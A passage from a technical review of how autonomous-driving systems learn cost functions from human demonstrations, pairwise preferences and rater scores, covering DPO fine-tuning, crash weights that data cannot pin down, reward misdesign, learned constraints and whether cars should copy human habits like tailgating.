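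Preferences differed significantly between tasks, as route preferences differed between situations in the PROCAB surveys. Even so, a cost function fitted to these students' trajectories could predict their driving well yet make a car drive more aggressively than many of them would like.

### What one comparison adds

A comparison shows a person two trajectories and asks which is better. In the closed-route example, the recorded trips showed only that a hard left costs 0.30 more than a minute, so $b = a + 0.30$. Suppose we now ask the driver to choose between two routes:

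- **A:** 12 minutes with one hard left, at a cost of $12a + b$
- **B:** 14 minutes with no hard lefts, at a cost of $14a$

A driver who answers consistently picks A if $b < 2a$, which here means $a > 0.30$. The answer therefore rules out every pair of weights with $a$ below 0.30 if the driver picks A, or above 0.30 if the driver picks B. The recorded trips fit a driver who is indifferent to time ($a = 0$) and one who dislikes delay ($a = 0.50$) equally well, but the first would pick B and the second would pick A.

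People make mistakes when they answer, so most methods model their choices with the same softmax as maximum-entropy IRL. The driver who dislikes delay then picks A 55% of the time and the indifferent one 43%, so a single answer is weak evidence. A starker choice gives stronger evidence. If A takes 10 minutes with five hard lefts and B takes 20 minutes with none, the first driver picks A 73% of the time and the second 18%. Choosing A then multiplies the odds of the first driver's weights over the second's by about four.

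Comparisons also let a researcher control what people know. In an earlier example, a driver who missed a cyclist and a driver who cared little about cyclists produced the same trajectories. If both watch a clip in which the cyclist is plainly visible and choose whether to slow, their choices no longer depend on whether they noticed the cyclist.

### Choosing the questions

A yes-or-no answer carries little information, so the choice of question matters. If every value of $a$ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the first query above rules out 30% of the range if the driver picks A and 70% if the driver picks B. A query comparing five hard lefts with eight extra minutes would rule out half the range either way.

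Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues automated this choice in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017). Their program builds two drivable trajectories from scratch so that either answer should rule out as much of the space of possible weights as possible. The cost had five features: closeness to the road edge, lane position, speed, heading and closeness to another car. A simulated user with known weights answered the queries, and after 200 queries the estimates were close to those weights. Estimates were less accurate when queries were built from randomly drawn weights or picked from a fixed set.

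The test with real people was less conclusive. In *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) reports that each person answered 10 queries and then rated driving produced by the learned weights and by altered ones. People preferred the learned weights, but these weights were very similar for most people. Sadigh attributes this similarity to the features and the simulator. The procedure may also have contributed, since everyone started from the same distribution and 10 answers can change five weights only by a limited amount.

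In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to learn an additional feature from people's answers. With this feature, the model predicted choices better than with hand-made features alone, and it gave different results for each user.

### Starting from a demonstration

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) explains that demonstrations give a broad but noisy picture of what someone wants, and that comparisons can then settle specific points. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) used Bayesian IRL to turn a demonstration into a starting distribution over the reward weights, then refined it with preference queries. In simulated driving, one demonstration and 10 queries did as well as 30 queries alone. Using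 three demonstrations helped only during the first 10 queries.

However, a computer generated those demonstrations by optimising the true weights. If Basu and colleagues are right, a person's own driving is a biased starting point for learning how they want a car to drive. Suppose a demonstration makes aggressive weights 50 times as likely as the defensive ones the person would prefer as a passenger. It would take about three answers as informative as the fourfold one above to offset that demonstration. Treating demonstrations as less reliable can reduce this problem, but someone has to choose how much to discount them.

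Palan and colleagues also tested people, though on a robot arm. Fifteen participants trained the arm with one demonstration and 15 queries, and separately with IRL alone, using five demonstrations. They significantly preferred the method that combined a demonstration with queries. Many had struggled to control the arm with a keyboard, so the advantage may be smaller in driving, where most people can demonstrate competently. Some also disliked waiting about 45 seconds for each query.

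Data from other drivers can instead provide the starting point for learning a user's preferences. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) builds a driver model from 22 recorded laps of a test track and uses it to answer 243 simulated comparisons before the real user answers any. *Personalized Autonomous Driving via Optimal Control* (2026) uses a questionnaire to ask users how much clearance they want, rather than inferring it.

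### How often people prefer something else

Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, compared recorded human drives with alternatives from a fixed vocabulary of trajectories. They used scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark in which the human had left the lane centre or made little progress, because they suspected that the benchmark's rules misjudge such driving. The paper's main author chose the better trajectory in each of 1,166 test pairs:

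| Type of pair | Recorded drive preferred | Alternative preferred |
|---|---|---|
| One keeps its lane, the other makes more progress | 608 (91.7%) | 55 (8.3%) |
| The alternative makes more progress than the recording | 304 (60.4%) | 199 (39.6%) |

The annotator preferred the alternative to the recorded driving in 22% of pairs overall. Song and colleagues picked difficult scenes and relied on one annotator, so this figure isn't an estimate for ordinary driving. Still, in the second row, the annotator often wanted a recorded driver to go further in the same time, so observers don't always prefer more cautious driving.

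Preferences in these scenes were also hard to determine. Song and colleagues had already discarded pairs that were too ambiguous, but *DriveJudge* (2026) removed more that lacked a clear preference, leaving 862 pairs. The judge that Song and colleagues trained reached 76% accuracy. Always choosing the recorded drive would have scored 78% on the test pairs, although the judge's input did not identify the recorded trajectory.

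Waymo's dataset, *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), uses scores instead of pairwise comparisons. It contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds showing rare situations, such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control. For the scored scenes, a model proposes up to 64 trajectories, and software narrows them to a small, varied set. Trained raters then pick three, including at least one good one, and score each from 0 to 10.

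Under Waymo's rubric, each trajectory starts with 10 points. Raters deduct two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They can deduct more when several faults occur together. If raters apply these rules literally, a trajectory whose only fault is a collision gets 8, the same as one that brakes unnecessarily and is inefficient. The scores therefore reflect the rubric as well as the raters' preferences.

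The rater feedback score grades a new plan by how close it comes to the three rated trajectories. At 11 m/s or more, a plan gets a trajectory's full score if its position three seconds ahead is within 4 metres of the trajectory along the road and 1 metre sideways. Beyond that the score falls quickly, so a plan 5 metres ahead of a trajectory rated 10 gets 5.6. A second check at five seconds allows wider margins. The final score cannot go below 4.

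*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the recorded drives averaged only 8.13 on this scale. This average can't be used to work out how often raters preferred something else, because a recording can lose points by falling between the rated trajectories, and the best of the three rated trajectories may itself score below 10. Some of the recordings also came from Waymo's software rather than a human driver. Still, imitating the recording is a different target from pleasing the raters. Among 19 entries to Waymo's 2025 challenge, Xu and colleagues found only a loose relationship between closeness to the recording and the rater score.

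### Fine-tuning driving models on preferences

Developers now use such judgements to adjust driving models that have already learned from recordings. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model. For a preferred trajectory $\tau_w$ and a rejected one $\tau_l$, *DriveDPO* (2025) gives the loss as

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tau_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(\tau_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_l)}\right]\right).$$

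Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from the reference. The loss is 0.69 when the two models are identical. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to 0.22 if the probability of the preferred trajectory doubles and that of the rejected one halves.

The preferences in this work often come from models rather than people. *DriveDPO* uses a reward model to pick the best and worst of several candidate trajectories. *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to select the best of 12 candidates, then pairs it with each of the other 11. Fine-tuning on these pairs, without any input from passengers, raised the driving model's score with Waymo's human raters by 11.94% and brought its trajectories 10.01% closer to the reference driving. The fine-tuned model also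 beat one trained to imitate the trajectory that human raters had scored highest.

Treating recorded drives as preferred and a model's own output as rejected takes even less effort, but the model can learn to favor the wrong features. In *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (2025), a model trained this way relied heavily on smoothness to distinguish the two, because the human recordings were smooth and the generated trajectories often weren't. It did so at the expense of things like staying on the road. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, also stresses that the method depends on informative pairs that reflect people's actual preferences. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) learns from each candidate separately instead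 of using pairs.

Rowe and colleagues used human ratings directly in training. Their model generates eight trajectories for a scene, and training makes the ones with higher rater scores more likely. With fewer than 500 rated scenes, this raised the score on Waymo's hidden test from 7.91 to 7.99, enough to lead the 2025 challenge. Adding 83 hours of Japanese driving to the earlier imitation training had produced a larger gain, raising the validation score from 7.95 to 8.12. Because the preference step optimized the same measure used to evaluate it, its gain is weak evidence that passengers would notice a difference.

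Waymo's score is still used, for instance in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026), which tests how strongly a driving model's written reasoning should influence its trajectory. Other work tries to match individual preferences. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) fine-tunes a model on human feedback while continuing to train it on recorded driving, so that it keeps its original abilities.

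### Riders, viewers and other road users

The students used a simulator and the other participants judged recorded scenes, so no one rated a ride in a moving car. The simulator was a projection screen with a steering wheel and pedals, and Basu and colleagues note that the lack of motion may have affected how fast the driving seemed. One student, who had earlier reported enjoying the feeling of acceleration, complained about the lack of motion. Judging a plotted trajectory is even less like riding in a car. Song and colleagues left comfort out of their analysis partly because people can't assess it reliably by eye. Repeating the four-style experiment on a test track would show whether people still prefer defensive driving when they feel real braking and cornering.

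People's answers also depend on the question. Sadigh gives the example query "is this trajectory safer than that one?", while Basu and colleagues asked about everyday use. A commuter could call the slower ride safer and still choose the faster one for getting to work. Weights fitted to the safety answer would exaggerate how much time that commuter would give up for safety. Researchers could measure the effect by showing people the same pair of trajectories and varying the wording of the question.

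People outside the car may have different preferences from its passengers. A passenger might prefer a three-second gap to the car ahead over a 1.5-second one. At 30 m/s, that adds 45 metres of empty road in front of each car, and if every car did the same, the lane would carry a little over half as much traffic. Researchers could ask both the passenger and the driver behind to rate a merge. If the two disagree, more comparisons would measure the disagreement more precisely, but the designer would still have to decide how much weight to give each person.

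## Tests of whether learned costs keep a car safe

A passenger can say which of two rides felt better, but a planner also has to account for crash risk. Recorded drives contain almost no crashes, so they provide little evidence about how large the cost of a crash should be.

### Crashes that never appear in the data

Suppose a cost function has a feature that is one if a trajectory ends in a crash and zero otherwise, with weight $w$. The maximum-entropy gradient for this weight is the crash rate that the model predicts minus the crash rate in the recordings:

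$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = P_w(\text{crash}) - \tilde{P}(\text{crash}).$$

If the drivers never crash but some candidate trajectories do, the second term is zero and the first is positive for every finite weight. The gradient always points towards a larger weight. For example, take two candidates that are identical except that one of them crashes. The predicted crash rate is $1/(1+e^w)$, and fitting from zero with a step size of one gives:

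| Steps | Crash weight | Predicted crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |

The likelihood keeps improving by smaller and smaller amounts and never reaches a maximum, so the data alone don't determine the final weight. An engineer can stop the fit early, as in the table, or subtract a penalty of $\tfrac{\mu}{2}w^2$ from the likelihood. With the penalty, the weight settles at 3.4 if $\mu$ is 0.01 and at 7.2 if $\mu$ is 0.0001.

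In the three-route example, a minute had a cost of 0.5. On that scale, a crash is as bad as nine minutes of delay if training stops after 100 steps, and as bad as 18 minutes if it stops after 10,000. A planner using the 100-step weight would accept a 10% chance of crashing to save one minute.

The recordings rule out very low weights. If drivers face this choice 1,000 times and never crash, the weight is probably above 5.8, because at a lower weight the chance of at least one crash would have been over 95%. But a million choices without a crash would raise this lower bound only to 12.7, or about 25 minutes of delay, and however many there were, they would not give an upper bound.

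If neither the demonstrations nor the candidate trajectories include a crash, both terms of the gradient for the collision weight are zero, so the weight stays at its initial value. With a penalty on large weights, it shrinks to zero. The candidates can lack crashes when a generator proposes only gentle trajectories, or when a filter removes the dangerous ones before training.

Drivers take small risks, so researchers could try to use the probability of a crash as the feature instead. If a driver is indifferent between waiting ten seconds and taking a gap that adds a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, that driver treats a crash as being as bad as ten million seconds of waiting. But this calculation requires the driver's own estimate of that probability, which a trajectory doesn't record.

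In practice, engineers set the trade-off between crash risk and delay when they choose the candidates, penalties and stopping time. Huang and colleagues did this openly by fixing the collision weight at −10 in their motorway model.

### Adding a safety reward to imitation

Another option is to learn ordinary driving from people and write the cost of danger by hand. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tested this at Waymo on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their policy maximises a safety reward plus the log probability of the recorded actions, so the recordings influence the policy most where data are plentiful, and the reward matters more in unfamiliar situations.

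The safety reward has two parts. The first is zero if the nearest vehicle is at least a metre away, and falls to −1 on contact. The second is zero if the car is at least a metre inside the road edge, and falls to −2 when it is a metre outside. Driving a metre off the road therefore carries twice the penalty of touching another vehicle, however fast the impact. As with RAIL's penalties, the designers chose this ratio.

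To find hard cases, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which ten-second recordings would lead to a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planners drove them again in simulation. They then trained each method on the hardest tenth of the recordings. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road, and progress is the distance covered along the route relative to the recorded car:

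| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Safety reward alone | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning with safety reward | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest 1% of scenes, the combined method had 38% fewer failures than adversarial imitation. Across all scenes, it drove less far and failed slightly more often, though the difference in failures was within the variation between training runs. The safety reward helped in situations with few recordings and made the car slower elsewhere.

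The slowness comes from the reward, which gives the highest possible score to a car parked in a safe place. Only the imitation term trains the policy to move. When Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress, the car went considerably further without a large increase in failures, but a large one made its driving worse.

They also examined 40 failures from each of the two best methods. Adversarial imitation clipped objects 16 times and left the road eight times. The combined method clipped objects eight times and left the road twice, but it also strayed into another lane seven times, which adversarial imitation never did. In another 15 of the combined method's failures, a replayed vehicle ran into the car after the car had departed from the recorded drive. A real driver might have braked, so the simulation probably overstates the combined method's failure rate.

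### Fine-tuning since 2025

Researchers now commonly train a policy by imitation and then fine-tune it with reinforcement learning in simulation.

*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained and tested a driving policy in photorealistic reconstructions of recorded streets. The policy first learned from 2,000 hours of human driving, then was trained further in 3,968 reconstructions of dense traffic. Reinforcement learning penalised it for hitting moving or stationary obstacles and for straying from the human driver's position or heading. On 337 unseen reconstructions, the collision ratio was 0.229 with imitation alone, 0.143 with reinforcement learning alone, and 0.089 with four reinforcement learning steps for every imitation step.

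One of their ablations comes close to a practical test of what happens when events are absent from the demonstrations. When they removed the penalty for hitting moving obstacles, the collision ratio was 0.238, no better than with imitation alone, despite 2,000 hours of good driving and the three remaining penalties. However, the surrounding traffic replayed its recorded motion, so the results are weak evidence of how the policy would negotiate with drivers who react.

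*RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, applies the same idea to a trajectory scorer. One network proposes trajectories and another ranks them, as in Motional's planners, but the ranking network learns from what happens after the car follows each choice. This reduced the collision rate by 56% compared with planners that generate trajectories by imitation alone.

On longer drives, fine-tuning improved a driving model in one study, but the model still failed on most routes. Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, fine-tuned a vision-language model that outputs driving plans, using a reward for route completion and penalties for collisions and traffic violations. On 36 simulated routes of one to two kilometres, the share completed successfully rose from 0% to 25%, and the overall driving score rose from 18.4 to 39.9.

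On Bench2Drive, whose routes average only 150 metres, the gain was much smaller. With the same underlying language model, overall success rose from 67.3% for the imitation-trained SimLingo to 68.2% for CLEAR. But success in traffic-sign scenarios, which SimLingo had learned to handle from demonstrations, fell from 82.5% to 67.9%, even though CLEAR's reward penalised running red lights and stop signs.

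Tests on real cars are rarer. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a closed-track test where a pedestrian dummy emerged into the path of a full-size car. With the original model, the car was travelling at a median of 3.98 m/s when the dummy appeared, 1.9 seconds from the point of conflict. With the best fine-tuned version, it was travelling at 2.87 m/s, 3.6 seconds away, and slowed down more afterwards. None of the versions brought the car to a full stop. The results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited because there were only five such trials.

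The results also depend on how safety is measured. In simulations reported in *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), the policy with the fewest collisions had 0.13 per episode, at an average collision speed of 4.59 km/h. Another policy had 0.20 per episode, but at an average of only 0.69 km/h. Although the second policy had more collisions, its collision rate multiplied by its average collision speed was about a quarter of the first policy's.

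A scorer can also leave out a criterion entirely. *AXE* (2026), which describes an entry to a closed-loop driving challenge, reports that its planner selects trajectories for collision avoidance, staying on the road, progress and similarity to human driving. These criteria don't include obeying traffic lights, so the planner can drive through a red light.

### Hand-written rewards that favour crashing

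These successes might suggest that engineers should simply write the whole cost by hand. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and found serious faults in most of their rewards. They proposed eight checks. Failing any of the first four shows a fault in the reward, while failing the others is a warning:

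1. The reward encourages a way of driving, such as staying in the lane centre, instead of measuring outcomes.
2. It ranks two trajectories in an order that people would agree is wrong.
3. It accepts more risk than people would.
4. It has a loophole, such as paying a car for progress while it drives in circles.
5. It omits something that matters, such as passenger comfort.
6. It counts the same outcome twice.
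7. Its designers tuned it by trial and error until the car drove well.
8. Its published description is incomplete.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination. Nine of the rewards contained enough detail for the comparison, and seven of them scored the crash higher than staying parked.

A designer can easily make the mistake of writing a reward that ranks crashing above staying parked. Suppose a completed trip earns 100 points, spread evenly along the route, and a crash subtracts 40. A car that crashes halfway earns $50 - 40 = 10$ points, while a parked car earns nothing.

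The two remaining rewards failed the third check, which finds the crash rate at which driving is only as good as staying parked. If $p$ is the probability of finishing the trip, this happens when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{finished}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crashed}},$$

where $G$ is the total reward. Raising the crash penalty to 100 in the example makes a crashed trip worth −50 points, so the break-even value of $p$ is one third. On ten-kilometre trips, the reward would approve of a car that crashes every ten kilometres. To demand a million kilometres per crash, the penalty would have to be ten million points, or 100,000 times the value of a trip.

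Under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could have crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still been rated acceptable. The drunk driver's crash rate is a rough estimate by Knox and colleagues. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

Designers have a reason to keep penalties low, because a policy that can't yet drive may respond to a large penalty by never moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a competent policy or raising the penalty gradually during training. Imitation provides such a policy, which is a good reason to combine the two methods.

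The same checks apply to learned costs, and a crash weight equal to nine minutes of delay badly fails the third. Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing every outcome in money. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million, which equals about 35 million minutes of a driver's time if an hour is worth $20. In the two-candidate example, a million clean choices could establish only that a crash is worse than 25 minutes of delay.

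Practice has improved less than the scores. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive way to validate driving rewards apart from these eight checks, which are hard to carry out by hand in complex traffic. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* reports that designers still usually tune the weights by hand, and a policy can exploit the easiest component of a combined score to raise the total.

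### Learning limits instead of prices

A planner can reject any trajectory that it predicts will cause a crash, instead of assigning crashes a cost. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. The safety filter in Motional's road tests had a similar role and greatly reduced takeovers.

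*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) tested a refinement layer with and without its hand-written check for overlap with obstacles. Over 36 simulated routes, there were 10 collisions with the check and 17 without it, while the distance driven barely changed. An increase is what one would expect, but counts this small could differ by chance.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to learn such limits from demonstrations. It takes the reward as known, for instance for reaching a destination quickly, and looks for a constraint that explains why drivers don't earn more of it. The policy solves

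$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \beta,$$

where $c$ is the constraint function and $\beta$ is the amount of violation allowed. Training alternates between finding the best policy under the current constraint and raising $c$ in situations that this policy enters but the drivers avoid.

Suppose the unconstrained policy closes to five metres behind a lorry to save time, and no recorded driver does so. The method assigns a high cost $c$ to that gap, so the next policy stays further back. This repeats until the policy no longer enters situations that the recorded drivers avoid. The size of $c$ matters less than the size of a crash weight would, because the planner treats the constraint as a limit and does not trade it against travel time.

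*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) used the highD motorway recordings to learn the distance a car must keep from other cars. The required distance grew with speed, from 60–80 metres at 20 m/s to 125–150 metres near 40 m/s, although the method was not given the rule that faster cars need more room.

That distance is a gap of three to four seconds, well above the two seconds that driving instructors commonly recommend. German motorway drivers are unlikely to treat four seconds as a minimum, so the learned boundary may instead show where most of the recorded cars were.

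The tests also used limits that researchers had chosen. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) set a maximum speed of 40 m/s and a minimum distance of 20 metres. A car travelling at 40 m/s and 20 metres behind another satisfies both limits, but it is following by just half a second. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced a method that lets the user choose how confident to be that the learned constraint is strict enough. The method violated these limits less often than earlier methods and earned more reward. This result is evidence that the method can recover a stated limit, but it doesn't measure crashes.

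Learning a constraint doesn't solve the problem of absent events either. Drivers may avoid a place because it is dangerous or illegal, or because they never needed to go there, and all three produce the same gap in the recordings. If the policy never tries a dangerous manoeuvre during training, $c$ gets no signal about it, just as the crash weight got none when no candidate crashed. A hard limit also cannot rank the available trajectories when they all break it.

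### Drivers who dislike risk

The earlier models assume that drivers care about average cost. Risk-sensitive IRL allows for drivers who give extra weight to bad outcomes, and is designed to infer that weight along with the costs. One version replaces the average cost over all outcomes with the average over the worst few per cent.

Suppose waiting for a larger gap has a cost of 2, while merging now has a 1% chance of a crash with a cost of 100. The average cost of merging is 1, so a driver who minimises average cost would usually merge. Crashes make up one fifth of the worst 5% of outcomes from merging, so the average cost of those outcomes is 20, and a driver who considers only them waits.

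A driver who minimises average cost but assigns a cost of 2,000 to a crash would also assign these merges a cost of 20, so observing them can't distinguish the two drivers. If the chance of a crash were 10%, merging would have a cost of 100 for the first driver and 200 for the second. If waiting had a cost of 150, the first would then merge and the second would wait. Real drivers almost never face such odds, but a simulator could present them.

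Even with suitable data, the problem of the unseen cyclist remains, because a driver who waits may dislike risk or may have overestimated it.

### Choosing better demonstrations

Engineers can also improve the recordings by removing poor driving or giving good driving more weight. This changes the observed feature averages that the model must match. If 80 drivers keep a two-second gap and 20 keep a gap of 0.8 seconds, the average is 1.76 seconds. Removing those 20 drivers raises it to 2 seconds. The fitted cost then describes the drivers the engineer considered good.

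The choice of training data can have a large effect on failure rates. When Lu and colleagues trained behaviour cloning on all their recordings, it failed in 9.74% of the hardest scenes. Training on only the hardest tenth cut this to 5.79%, without any safety reward. Using only the hardest 1% raised it to 7.66%, probably because too few examples remained.

Adding demonstrations can also make a driving policy worse. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot to closed-loop driving, reports that removing a block of additional imitation samples raised the policy's score by 0.033 (interval 0.014 to 0.054).

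Another approach repairs imperfect demonstrations. Drivers who take over from an automated car react in a hurry, so their corrections are not always good examples. In *Improving While Deployed*, the original model succeeded in 70.9% of difficult closed-loop scenarios. Imitating the takeovers directly raised this to 75.3%, and the full method, which refines them first, raised it to 81.6%.

If engineers remove every drive with a near miss, they also lose the examples of drivers recovering from one. The remaining recordings contain fewer dangerous situations, so the absence of crashes is even less informative.

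### Speeding, tailgating and predictability

A model that fits drivers' behaviour will also fit their bad habits, though not always in an obvious way. Suppose drivers average 33 m/s where the limit is 30 m/s, with a typical variation of 1 m/s. A cost function that rewards speed will learn that they prefer to go fast. One that penalises the squared difference from the limit cannot represent a preference for 33 m/s. It gives that feature a weight of only 0.05, as if the drivers hardly cared about their speed, compared with 0.5 for equally steady drivers who average 30 m/s.

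Tailgating is hard to recognise as a fault because it usually causes no harm. At 30 m/s, a gap of 0.8 seconds is 24 metres. If the car ahead brakes hard and the driver behind takes a second to react before braking equally hard, the second car needs a gap of 30 metres, so it hits the first. In a recording where nobody brakes hard, the short gap only saves time. IRL then infers that the driver accepts short gaps, and a planner that uses the inferred cost will also leave short gaps.

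Defenders of human-like driving reply that it is safer because other people can predict it. Hu and colleagues note that unpredictable automated cars can disrupt surrounding traffic. In one of Lu and colleagues' simulations, the policy trained on the safety reward alone slowed in the middle of a junction, and the car behind hit it. The policy that also imitated people kept its speed and got through.

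*Lao Siji* provides more systematic evidence about timing. Its final policy had 44 at-fault front collisions over three training runs, and the human driver's timing was known for 35. In 31 of these, the policy was ahead of the human, typically by two seconds. Many involved crossing or oncoming traffic, where going two seconds early can mean entering a gap that the human let pass.

This evidence supports copying people's decisions about when to go and when to wait, but not how closely they follow, because a car that keeps a steady three-second gap is no harder to predict than one that keeps a gap of 0.8 seconds. Whether to copy speeding is less clear, because a car doing 30 m/s among others doing 33 will make some drivers brake or overtake, and both manoeuvres carry some risk. In Lu and colleagues' junction example, the car behind was replaying a recording and could not brake, so the crash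 makes slowing down look more dangerous than it is. A fairer test would use traffic that reacts, and vary the car's speed, following distance and timing separately.

Waymo's record suggests that a car can drive safely among human drivers without copying their traffic violations. Its validation layer checks trajectories against traffic laws, and its cars had far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the IIHS comparison.
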